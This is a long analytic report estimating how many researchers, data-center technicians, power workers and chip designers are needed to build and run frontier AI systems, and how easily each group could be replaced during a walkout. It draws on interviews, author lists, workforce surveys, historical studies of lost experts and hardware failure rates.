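The minimum crew is the smallest team that could carry out a given task with today's tools and knowledge. Its size differs greatly between reproducing a known model and building a better one.

OpenAI's figure of five to ten people is the best available for repeating a training run inside a leading laboratory. It is plausible because a repeat can skip most of the experiments that take up about half the computing in a new project, and because software now handles most interruptions. The number can't be much lower, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Besides these five to ten people, the laboratory would still need its data-center staff and the engineers who maintain its shared software.

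A team that had the computing power but not the laboratory's code and data would have to be larger. The following allowances are rough guesses for people who already have experience with large models:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Collecting and preparing data | 4–10 |
| Architecture and small-scale tests | 3–8 |
| Cluster software | 5–15 |
| Monitoring and repair | 5–8 |
| Post-training and evaluation | 5–15 |
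| Total | 22–56 |

That suggests about 20 to 60 people. For comparison, the OPT-175B paper had 19 authors, who were reproducing a model whose makers had published an outline of the method but not the code. They did little of what now counts as post-training, so a similar project today should need more than 19 people. When a laboratory releases the finished model, as DeepSeek did with V4, others can use it without repeating the training.

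A new frontier model is harder to estimate. Applying the median share of 20% to DeepSeek's 270 researchers and engineers gives 54 full-time equivalents, but that share is probably too low for a company that made few products and concentrated on research. A share of 40% to 80% gives 108 to 216, though the model was still a few months behind the best. For GPT-4.5, the only figure we have is "hundreds". If that meant 200 to 500 people who gave about 80% of their time, the total would be 160 to 400 full-time equivalents.

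These figures suggest a minimum crew of about 100 to 400 people for a new frontier model. Gemini 2.5's 3,295 authors would fit within that range if they spent, on average, 12% of their time or less on the model. The low end assumes a well-run team that makes good use of published methods, and it could fall further as AI agents take over more of the engineering. The high end allows for a much larger cluster than the laboratory has used before and the failures that brings.

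Even 400 people would be less than half the smallest estimate of the model staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. If half of that staff went on strike, the rest might still be able to make the next model if they had enough people with each necessary skill, though it would take longer and other projects would suffer. A much smaller strike could do more damage if everyone who understood the cluster software joined it.

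## How many others could do the work of the leading researchers

If the 100 to 400 people who could build a new frontier model walked out, their employer would need others to take over. Estimates of the number of people who could replace them range from fewer than 150 to more than half a million, because each estimate counts a different group.

| Group | Size | Area | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fit to be trusted with a very large amount of computing | under 150 | World | One executive's opinion, 2025 |
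| The same people plus other very valuable contributors | about 650 | World | The same executive's opinion |
| People able to build a frontier model | under 1,000 | World | Opinions of industry insiders, 2024–25 |
| Highly technical researchers at consulting firms | about 1,100 | World | Statistical estimate from résumés, 2026 |
| People who develop AI systems | about 519,000 | United States | Job postings and employee profiles, 2026 |

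The three smallest groups are roughly nested. The consultants mostly work outside the laboratories, and the last row leaves out everyone in London or Beijing.

### Where the numbers come from

The best-known figure is "fewer than 1,000" people. Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks, gave it in December 2024 in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), where he compared the search for such people to looking for the basketball star LeBron James. Three months later, Goldman (2025), in *Inside the AI talent wars where research scientists get multimillion-dollar stock grants*, attributed the same number to several unnamed insiders. At that point it meant people qualified to build the most advanced language models of the day. By December, Fortune (2025) was applying it to people who could push the frontier "on their own", which is much harder. The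 number had stayed the same for a year even though the laboratories were hiring fast. It is an opinion repeated within the industry, and no published count supports it.

The lower figures come from David Luan, who then ran Amazon's research laboratory for artificial general intelligence and had earlier led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an interview from August 2025, Heath asked him how many people could plan and carry out the entire training of a frontier model. Luan said the number he would trust with a giant amount of computing was "probably sub-150". He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of the 150. He agreed with Heath that the total was still less than 1,000.

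Luan's own figures add up to 650. The 1,000 came from his interviewer, a deputy editor at The Verge, which had published Rao's estimate eight months earlier, so the interview is weak support for that number. Luan knew the field well, but he was also using the scarcity of AI researchers to explain why their enormous pay was rational.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 has 3,295 authors, more than three times the number of people in the world who the insiders think could build a frontier model. The insiders must be counting only people who could lead such a project or do a large part of it themselves.

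The half-million figure comes from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, which defined AI development jobs as those that need specialized knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It trained a classifier to recognize these jobs in American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people held them. The definition leaves out people who use AI tools in other jobs, so the result is well below earlier counts of the AI workforce. But it includes anyone who fine-tunes or deploys a model, such as an engineer who adapts an existing model for an insurance company and may never have worked on a large training run. The insiders' 1,000 people would be about 0.2% of the total, even if all of them lived in the United States.

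Consultants are a more useful reserve than most of that half-million, because they already sell their work by the project. For a 2026 estimate, researchers screened 2,121 organizations and found 403 that offered broad machine-learning consulting. They scored the employees' LinkedIn résumés with keyword filters and language models, then used a statistical model to estimate how many were highly technical researchers. Their median estimate was 1,121, with an 80% chance that the true number lay between 252 and 3,165.

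They also checked some of the firms' work. They approached 97 firms, received 20 applications and invited eight to a three-day research and engineering trial. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work. The eight had volunteered and been selected, so their results are a poor guide to the other 395. Safety research also often uses models that somebody else has trained. A laboratory could probably hire such people within weeks to run experiments or build software environments, but the trial didn't test whether they could keep a training run on 100,000 accelerators going.

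### How newcomers reach the frontier

Luan thinks it takes surprisingly little time to become one of the best researchers. Some of the leading researchers in 2025 had started only three or four years earlier. He also said people from physics or quantitative finance, and even undergraduates with some research experience, quickly become very useful if they work beside a few colleagues who have learned from earlier training runs.

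On that account, turning a beginner into a leader takes three or four years, but one of the 500 strong contributors might need only months. The group is probably larger now than when Rao and Luan described it, because people who entered the field when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 have now had their three or four years.

The number of people who could do this work may also be small partly because there are so few positions. To show that you can run a huge training project, you need a huge cluster, and only a few companies have one. Luan expects the number of positions on the best-funded projects to stay limited even as the field grows. In model training, one person's work in the first stage affects everybody who works on later stages, because they are all changing the same model, whereas software engineers can divide a word processor into parts and work on them separately. Luan would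 therefore rather have ten of the best people than 100 of middling ability.

If he is right, some of the 500 could already do the work of the 150, but nobody has let them try. An employer that lost its leading researchers would have to promote these people and accept a higher risk of a wasted training run.

Luan also said that the job of a frontier laboratory is to build a factory that repeatedly turns out better models, and that the laboratories had learned to do this reliably. This makes individuals look less important, because the more of the method is in a laboratory's software and procedures, the less it loses when any one person leaves. Yet he would trust no more than 150 people with a large cluster, so he evidently thought the factory needed experienced managers.

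### Why very high pay does not prove that a person is irreplaceable

In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was offering some researchers more than $10 million a year, according to a venture capitalist quoted in Goldman's *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (2025). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains how such pay could arise even if these researchers were only slightly better than their colleagues, so the pay alone doesn't show that nobody else could do their work.

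The explanation goes back to the economist Sherwin Rosen, who described what he called the superstar effect. It needs two conditions:

- One person's work can reach a very large market.
- Several less able people can't easily replace one who is more able.

Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds. Billions of people could watch him, and two slightly slower runners could not have combined to beat him, so a tiny difference in speed produced a large difference in fame and income.

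AI research seems to meet both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, which depends on a handful of models, so one improvement can reach all those users. A laboratory also cannot make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them, because it has only enough computing power for a limited number of experiments.

Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar is better at choosing what to test, and so gets useful insights from three of the ten, while a very good researcher gets them from two. Adding more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

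If the superstar leaves and a very good successor takes over, the laboratory finds two insights per round instead of three, so progress that would have taken 12 months takes 18. That delay could seriously hurt the laboratory in a race, but the work continues. If each insight is worth $50 million to the company, it could sensibly pay the superstar up to $50 million more per round than the successor for the third insight. If the market doubled, the company could afford to double this premium, but the successor would still find two-thirds as many insights. Pay can therefore rise a great deal without anyone becoming harder to replace.

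The weak point is the ratio of three to two, which Epoch AI made up for illustration. It knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers. If the best researcher found five insights for every one that a successor found, 12 months of progress would take the successor five years, and we could not infer that ratio from researchers' pay. The example also assumes that all very good researchers would pick the same experiments. If their hunches differ, a laboratory could compare them and might get closer to three insights.

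High pay has other causes too. Leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and a rival may pay a great deal for that knowledge. The old employer still has the results, so it loses much less than the new employer gains. Many of the best-paid people also manage teams. And companies that believe the winner will take everything may pay almost any amount for a slightly better chance of winning.

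Ordinary pay does not show that someone is easy to replace, just as a part's low price did not show that Ford could do without it.

### What departures and new laboratories show

Laboratories have lost important people often enough that we can look at what happened next.

DeepSeek marked 10 of the roughly 270 researchers and engineers on its V4 list as having left, or just under 4%. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026), a Chinese newspaper counted at least five core members who had left since mid-2025, and they had worked on base models, reasoning, recognizing printed text, and models that handle images. DeepSeek still released V4, so it could evidently cope with losing a few specialists over several months. This is only weak evidence about a walkout, because the ten had contributed before they left, they presumably had time to hand over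 their work, and nearly all their colleagues stayed. V4 also seems to have come out months late. ChinaTalk attributes the delay to a failed training run during a change of hardware, but outsiders can't tell whether the departures lengthened it.

xAI lost far more of its leaders. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with 11 others, and by the end of March 2026 all 11 had left, as The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) reports. Eight of them went after the start of January, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, the main stage of a training run, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders*. Musk said that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". It hired nearly a dozen people in a few weeks and looked again at candidates it had previously turned down.

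xAI survived, but it had trouble keeping up. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were his way of catching up. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, notes that this report comes from five anonymous insiders who spoke to The Information.

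The founders' departure may not explain the lag, because Mint already described xAI as trailing OpenAI and Anthropic in March, when the last of them had only just left. Musk was also restructuring the company and cutting teams, so he may have been glad to see some of them leave, whereas a strike takes away people the employer wants to keep. The case does show that a laboratory can lose every founding researcher and keep competing, at least when its owner can spend $60 billion on help.

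Meta's hiring gives some evidence of how fast a rich company can put together a new team. By June 2025 most of the researchers who had developed its original Llama model had left. Zuckerberg was recruiting about 50 people for a "superintelligence" group and planned to invest up to $15 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would join Meta. Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after Goldman described the recruiting, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark*.

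Ten months is the best real-world figure we have for replacing the leadership of a frontier project, but Meta already had clusters, data, software and many engineers. We also can't judge from a release date how the model compared with the best of its time. Above all, Meta hired from its rivals. Goldman names a principal researcher at Google DeepMind who was expected to join, and several others who turned Zuckerberg down and went to OpenAI or Anthropic. If the leading researchers at every laboratory had refused to work, Meta would have had almost nobody to recruit.

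Most departures share this limitation as a test because the people who leave keep working in the same industry. Google paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer architecture behind modern language models, along with part of his team. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). At least 19 current and former OpenAI employees had joined Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. In January 2026 three members of the start-up's founding team returned to OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem.

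These moves make any one company's researchers look fairly replaceable. They don't show whether the industry could replace all its leading researchers, since moving from Google to OpenAI doesn't change the total number. If Luan's 150 people were spread evenly over ten companies, each company would have 15 and could try to recruit replacements from the other 135. Nearly all 150 would have to refuse to work for a determined employer to deny it their help, and whether they could act together is a separate question.

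### Two studies of experts who disappeared

We have to look outside AI to learn what happens when experts leave and their employer can't easily hire them back. Economists have studied two cases in which the losses had little to do with how well the employer was doing, so they could separate the effects of the losses from their causes.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities. They included about 13% to 18% of the scientists in physics, chemistry and mathematics, depending on the field. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a 2016 paper by the economist Fabian Waldinger, compared departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few or none. It made the same comparison for departments whose buildings Allied bombs had destroyed.

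Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, a noticeable drop but far from a collapse. A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments recovered, but those that lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century later. Losing star scientists did much more harm, because stars attract other good scientists.

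In an earlier paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that the scientists who kept their posts became less productive when their colleagues left, even when those colleagues had been outstanding. So what the departments lost was the work of the people who were dismissed and, later, of people who would have come to join them.

This suggests that losing famous researchers in AI might do the most damage slowly, by making recruiting harder. But scientists in the 1930s could often work alone or in small groups, while the people on a training run depend on one another every day. If Luan is right that every choice affects every other, the colleagues who stay behind at an AI laboratory would suffer more than Waldinger's physicists did. They might also recover faster, because a laboratory with money can recruit from the whole world, and German universities under the Nazis could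 not.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?*, a 2022 working paper by Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, studied losses on a much smaller scale. It used German employment records to follow firms after about 34,000 unexpected employee deaths and compare them with similar firms where nobody had died. If a firm could immediately hire an equally good replacement at the same wage, a death should not affect what it paid its other employees.

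After a worker died, the remaining workers on average received higher wages and became more likely to stay with the firm. Employers were apparently paying to keep people who already knew the job because outsiders were not a perfect substitute. The gains went to workers in the same occupation as the person who had died. When that person had been highly skilled or specialized, coworkers in other occupations saw their wages fall, which suggests that their work had become less valuable without the specialist.

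Wages are an indirect measure, and one death in a firm is very different from a walkout by a hundred people. Still, the pattern suggests that if half of the engineers who understand a laboratory's cluster went on strike, the other half would become more valuable to the company, which would have good reason to offer them more money to stay. It also suggests that researchers who design experiments for that cluster would have less to do, even if they took no part in the strike.

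### How DeepSeek formed a new pool in China

None of this helps an employer when nobody yet has the skills it needs. The clearest evidence of how people develop such skills concerns DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected the names of 223 people credited on the company's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications that records authors' institutions. It listed affiliations for 201 of them.

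Of these, 111, or 55%, had only had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston dispute the common press account that DeepSeek succeeded with young, inexperienced researchers. The median DeepSeek author had a respectable 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 system card.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The total had grown from 223 authors to 356, even though the researchers had tightened their rules for inclusion. The total includes people who had left DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how many still worked there. But at least 133 new people were credited on the work of a near-frontier laboratory in about a year. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions.

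Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers. The first study found the same number on all five papers it covered. Anyone on all seven must also be on those five, so these should be the same people. DeepSeek seems to have kept its core while adding new staff, and Luan says newcomers learn fastest this way. The author lists don't show whether all 31 still work there, since V4's list includes people who have left.

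The 2025 study's list of American affiliations includes a cancer center, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. Many Chinese researchers have the same name in Latin letters, so OpenAlex has probably mixed up some of DeepSeek's authors with other people. Such errors would add foreign institutions to careers spent entirely in China, so the true share of purely Chinese careers could be higher than 53.5%. It could also be lower, because the catalog would not show that a student had gone abroad if they published nothing there. The authors also include some data annotators and business staff, who would not be able to train a model.

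The main finding probably holds despite these problems. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, recruited most of the people it needed in China, where researchers had little access to the leading American laboratories. It had computing power, a small core of experienced people and a supply of well-trained graduates. Other countries or companies with the same three things could probably do something similar within a few years.

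That is too slow to break a strike, but it limits how long any one group of researchers can expect to stay hard to replace. DeepSeek's staff would also keep working during a walkout in San Francisco. American companies could hardly hire them as a team, but could start from the models and methods DeepSeek publishes.

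## The people who build and run large data centers

If a laboratory's researchers left, its existing models would keep running only while other people kept the servers powered, cooled and repaired. Many of those people work for other companies. For example, OpenAI uses the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, but Oracle operates the computers there, and Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency mining company, developed the site.

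### Builders and permanent staff

It takes far more people to build a data center than to run one, and announcements often add the two numbers together. Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction in El Paso and a little over 300 once the site is open, as Skinner (2026) reports in *How many jobs do data centers create?*

At Abilene, the developers expected a peak of 5,000 construction workers in May 2025, according to Converge Digest. By September, Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 on site every day. By June 2026, up to 9,000 workers had put in nearly 20 million hours, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), a post on Oracle's blog. A permanent staff of 1,000, each working 1,800 hours a year, would need 11 years to match that.

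Estimates of Abilene's permanent staff range from 57 to nearly 1,700 because they cover different things. The 57 jobs were a guaranteed minimum, and Crusoe expected more than 100 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Oracle gave the higher figure in September 2025, and it included a nearby expansion that Microsoft has since acquired, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Oracle now expects about 1,000 long-term jobs at the finished campus, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). A reporter interviewed by Texas Standard put the number at about 300.

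Pitcock (2026) claims in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that an Oracle site typically has more than a thousand staff. But for its campus in Saline Township, Michigan, Oracle promises only 450 or more jobs. Oracle has a reason to give high job figures, since jobs help it win local support and tax breaks.

The figures for xAI's Colossus in Memphis are less reliable. They are collected in *Imported talent, local pollution*, an article in Oligarch Watch, a newsletter critical of the company. The local chamber of commerce promised 500 jobs. A state senator who supports the project said in June 2025 that xAI had about 300 employees there and 1,100 contractors building and maintaining the site. In early 2026 the newsletter found only 99 employees through LinkedIn and other online sources. This is surely an undercount, because technicians and guards are less likely than researchers to have public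 profiles.

The table adds a campus that Microsoft announced in June 2026 for Pecos, Texas. The company expects "hundreds" of permanent jobs there, which this report treats as 200 to 900. The capacity figures for Abilene and Colossus come from Tom's Hardware and from Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025).

| Site | Builders | Permanent staff | Power | Staff per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | up to 9,000 | 300 to 1,000, when finished | about 1,200 MW | 25 to 83 |
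| Colossus 1 | 1,100 contractors, some on maintenance | 99 to 300 | about 300 MW | 33 to 100 |
| Pecos | over 6,000, expected peak | 200 to 900, expected | 2,000 MW | 10 to 45 |

A site that draws as much power as a large city may therefore have fewer employees than a big hospital. Larger sites probably need fewer people per megawatt, because one control room or front gate can serve several buildings. But no company has published an audited count for any of the three, and contractors may do work at one site that employees do at another.

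### Who keeps a site running

Electrical technicians look after the transformers, switchgear, batteries and generators. Mechanical technicians look after the pumps, chillers and pipes that carry heat away from the chips. A data center can run without these technicians until something breaks, but then their absence can matter within minutes, because a rack of accelerators without coolant has to shut down almost at once. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, surveyed more than 800 owners and operators for its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). Among those who had suffered an outage in the previous three years, 56% said power was the main cause of the most damaging one.

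Hardware technicians replace failed accelerators, cables and power supplies. Without these repairs, the site would gradually lose capacity as servers failed. Logistics staff order the parts, and security guards control who gets into the buildings.

Network engineers and site-reliability engineers, who keep the software and servers available to users, can do most of their work from another city. They find faulty machines, restart them and move work to other machines. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that site-reliability engineers on Delta, an American research supercomputer, reset the whole server when one of its accelerators is faulty. This can take up to 48 hours, including the wait for other jobs on the server to finish, maintenance and rebooting. If nobody did this, even servers with nothing physically wrong with them would drop out of service.

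Local headcounts leave out most of these engineers because they often look after many sites at once. A strike by 50 of them could affect more computing power than a strike by everyone who works at Abilene.

### Filling one post around the clock

A post is a position that someone has to fill at all times, such as the electrical technician on duty. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Vacation, sickness and training raise the number. If each person is away for eight weeks a year, they work 44 × 40 = 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the post takes 8,760 / 1,760 ≈ 5 people.

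During Abilene's first phase, Oracle advertised at least 35 jobs for data center technicians, according to Data Center Dynamics. If all 35 worked in rotation, with five people covering each post, seven would be on duty at any time. At the same ratio, a permanent staff of 1,000 would have no more than 200 people on site at three in the morning, and a staff of 300 would have no more than 60.

In an emergency, a company can manage with far fewer technicians. Two people can fill a post if each works 12 hours a day, seven days a week, so seven posts need 14 people instead of 35. If 21 of the 35 technicians went on strike, the other 14 could still cover every post for a few weeks, though tired people make more mistakes and nobody would be left to call in for a large repair.

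### How hard each trade is to replace

Hardware technicians are among the easier staff to replace. Pitcock (2026), in *Project Jupiter*, describes a paid 12-week course that Oracle will start in 2027 for people with no degree and no data center experience. Elon Musk said SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, had divided construction work such as laying network cables into tasks that former baristas and shelf stackers could learn in days, according to Journal de l'économie's *Elon Musk déclare que d'anciens baristas et employés de rayons*. Musk was praising his own method, and finding a fault in a rack that is already in use takes more experience than those construction tasks. Twelve weeks is probably enough to train replacements for routine repairs if enough experienced people remain to supervise.

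In autumn 2026 SpaceX also offered its own employees 20% more pay to spend six weeks in Memphis or nearby Southaven helping to expand Colossus, according to Mint's *SpaceX’s 20% pay rise for temporary relocation*. SpaceX could presumably make the same offer during a strike.

If a data center's staff went on strike, security firms could supply replacement guards within days. Electricians take years to train, but about 71,000 work in Texas, according to TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. If 100 of the permanent staff at the Abilene data center were electricians, they would be 0.14% of that total. Data centers were offering electricians $35 an hour when a contractor in Abilene could afford about $20, and the same premium would attract replacements during a strike. At a site still under construction, some of those replacements would already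 be there and would have installed the equipment themselves.

A newly hired electrician still wouldn't know the site. In the Uptime survey, 89% of operators who reported a serious outage said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. This suggests that much of the risk comes from decisions such as which breaker to open first, and that a replacement crew would get more of them wrong. Operations managers and senior technicians who know the site's quirks are therefore probably the hardest to replace. Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) found that about three-quarters of the people who left data centers owned by the companies that use them had worked there for more than three years. Junior staff are in the shortest supply and change jobs the most, so the industry is used to replacing them.

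Remote engineers may be even harder to replace at a company that wrote its own control software. Other cloud companies employ people with similar skills, but newcomers would need months to learn the software, and mistakes in it can affect many sites at once.

### Shortages that delay construction

In 2026, 53% of the operators Uptime surveyed had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors. Electrical skills were in short supply for 38%, up from 25% in 2023, and the same share reported a shortage of junior operations staff. Uptime's respondents mostly run conventional data centers, but large AI sites need even more electrical equipment.

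These figures mostly show that the industry is growing faster than it can hire, not that data-center workers could shut it down. About 20,000 electricians leave the trade in the United States each year, one in three is between 50 and 70 years old, and electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data center, according to the electricians' union. A company that can't find enough electricians opens its next building late, but it can still run the buildings it has, where the electrical work is maintenance.

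The builders also have more power over future capacity than present capacity. According to an autumn 2026 copy of Oracle's *AI Data Centers*, the company had delivered 75% of Abilene's planned capacity. If every builder had walked off the site then, the remaining 25% would have been late, but the capacity already delivered would have kept running.

Construction workers are better organized than most AI staff. Oracle's agreement with the builders of its Michigan campus covers 14 skilled-trade unions. But unions usually promise in such agreements not to strike while the work lasts, so these unions may have given up that option before construction began.

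### How long a site could run without repairs

IBM found that between 2% and 5% of the hardware in its Vela and Blue Vela AI clusters failed each month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If we read this as the share of working servers that fail, and nobody repairs or replaces any of them, the share still working after *t* months is

*S(t)* = (1 − *f*)^*t*

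where *f* is the monthly failure rate. The table adds a rate of 10% for newer or less reliable machines.

| Monthly failure rate | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 78% | 34 months |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 14 months |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 7 months |

Another measurement gives a similar answer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 accelerators that averaged at most 56.6 hours between failures, or about 13 failures a month. If each failure disabled a server with eight accelerators, the cluster would lose 13 × 8 / 3,000 ≈ 3.5% of its capacity a month. That probably overstates the permanent losses, because a reset clears many faults. But Nvidia's H100 accelerators had memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, and the even newer chips at Abilene may be worse.

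Network equipment would last longer. Each month at Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch failed, and 0.051% of those switches had critical errors or crashed. At those rates, more than 99% of the links and more than 99% of the switches would still work after a year without repairs.

So a site could keep answering users' questions for months without hardware technicians, though it would gradually lose capacity. At IBM's rates, it would lose between 6% and 14% of its servers while replacements took a 12-week course. The operator could also reserve the remaining machines for its most important customer. If 5% of the machines failed each month, a ministry that needed only a tenth of the site's capacity would have enough for almost four years. A large training run is more fragile because it needs thousands of accelerators to work together.

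All this assumes that remote engineers keep moving work to healthy servers and that power and cooling never fail. The second assumption is weaker, since even with staff on duty, 47% of the organizations in the Uptime survey had an outage that affected their operations within three years. About 44% of sites usually have a full duplicate of their power equipment, and another 40% have one more unit than they need. With one spare, the first failure does no harm, but if nobody repairs it, a second can shut down part of the site.

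That second failure could come on the first day or a year later, and there is little data for predicting when, because operators don't leave large sites untended. For a site with no facility technicians, a buffer of a few weeks to a few months is a reasonable guess. Replacing the technicians could take less time than that, because managers, equipment makers' service engineers and staff from other sites could cover the essential posts within days. Electrical and mechanical technicians would do the most damage if they left just before a major fault, but refusing to work doesn't let them choose when one happens.

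They would also have to stop work at many sites, because large cloud companies can move a model to another data center if they have room there. Keeping an existing model available to a few customers takes only a small share of a frontier laboratory's computing power.

### The grid and power-plant staff

Every site also depends on people outside it, including the control-room operators who balance electricity supply and demand, the line crews, and the people who run power plants and gas pipelines. Fortune (2025) reported that Memphis's public utility had to schedule a new substation before Colossus could draw its first 150 megawatts from the grid, and that xAI used temporary generators in the meantime. A second 150 megawatts was still under review.

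A company that builds its own power plant depends less on the utility's staff and more on turbine operators and the gas supply. Only Colossus 1 draws firm power from the grid, while xAI generates its own electricity for the later buildings, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Lockwood notes that Abilene's developers applied in January 2025 to build a 360.5-megawatt gas plant as backup. It could supply about 30% of the finished campus's power, enough to keep selected models running through a long grid outage.

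Power workers could stop far more computing than any data-center crew, but only by also putting homes and hospitals at risk. A crew at a private power plant could confine the damage to one company, but that crew would be small, and the company could look for replacements among all gas turbine operators.

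## Chip designers and the CUDA software engineers

Technicians and power workers keep installed accelerators running. Chip designers work on accelerators that won't reach a data center for a year or more, so AI users would take much longer to notice if the designers stopped work than if the technicians or power workers did.

Nvidia had about 42,000 employees in 38 countries at the end of its fiscal year on 25 January 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). About 31,000 worked in research and development, and 11,000 in sales, marketing, operations and administration. But Nvidia also develops graphics cards for games, computers for cars and its own AI models, which means far fewer than 31,000 people work on its AI chips.

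More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software. If everyone in research and development is an engineer, fewer than 15,500 work on hardware. Nvidia doesn't publish how many of them work on one generation of accelerators, and a generation is now a family of parts. Blackwell, which Nvidia launched in its 2025 fiscal year, includes three kinds of processor, network adapters and the switch chips that connect everything. Nvidia also works on several generations at once. If its hardware engineers did nothing else and were spread evenly over three generations, each generation would have about 5,000. Many of them work on other products, so a few thousand per generation is a reasonable guess.

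CUDA engineers are just as hard to count. On the same assumption, at least 15,500 people would work in software, but that includes people who write drivers for games and programs for self-driving cars. A few thousand of them may work on CUDA and its main libraries.

Nvidia's turnover in fiscal 2026 was only 3.7%. At that rate, about 1,150 people leave research and development each year. If the current staff walked out, the company would have few recent former employees to call on and would have to hire from its rivals.

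Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators, and in August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was looking to start a chip-design effort too, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Google calls its chips tensor processing units, or TPUs. Amazon's come from Annapurna Labs, a company it bought in 2015. Neither company publishes the size of its design group. The best clue is a February 2025 Reuters report, carried in The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, that OpenAI had 40 chip engineers and would need to hire hundreds more to match the programs at Google or Amazon. Each of those programs therefore probably employs at least several hundred engineers. Total headcount is a poor guide to the number of accelerator designers at Alphabet, and also at AMD, which competes with Nvidia in accelerators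 but also designs processors for personal computers and game consoles.

### How engineers design an accelerator

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, took less than 20 months from the initial architecture to the first finished chip, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). Nine of those months passed between the first lines of design code and tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory. A factory typically needs about six months to produce the first chips, so the architecture took at most about five months (20 − 9 − 6).

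| Step | Main skills | Time for Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Computer architecture, knowledge of AI models | up to about 5 months |
| Logic design, verification and physical design | Hardware programming, testing, circuit layout | 9 months in all |
| Tape-out to first chips | Mostly the factory's | about 6 months |
| Bring-up | Electronics, software, finding faults | from May 2026 |

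Architects decide how much of the chip to give to arithmetic, memory and communication. They have to guess what AI models will look like two or three years later, when the chip is in use. Jalapeño's architects divided the chip into 64 slices and paired each with its own part of the memory, which makes delays more predictable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

Logic designers then write code, called RTL (register-transfer level), that specifies how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock. Verification engineers run the code in simulation and try to make it fail. Testing the code often takes more people than writing it, because nobody can rewire a finished chip.

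In physical design, other engineers turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. They have to make sure signals arrive on time and prevent parts of the chip from overheating, which requires detailed knowledge of the factory's process. The three kinds of work overlap because a layout problem can force a change in the logic.

A tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars. If the chip doesn't work, the engineers have to find the fault and tape out again, which would add about six months. An inexperienced replacement crew could lose that time through one mistake.

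Bring-up begins when the first chips arrive. Engineers power them up, look for faults and write the software needed to use them. They may also revise the design. The second version of the Jalapeño chip delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*.

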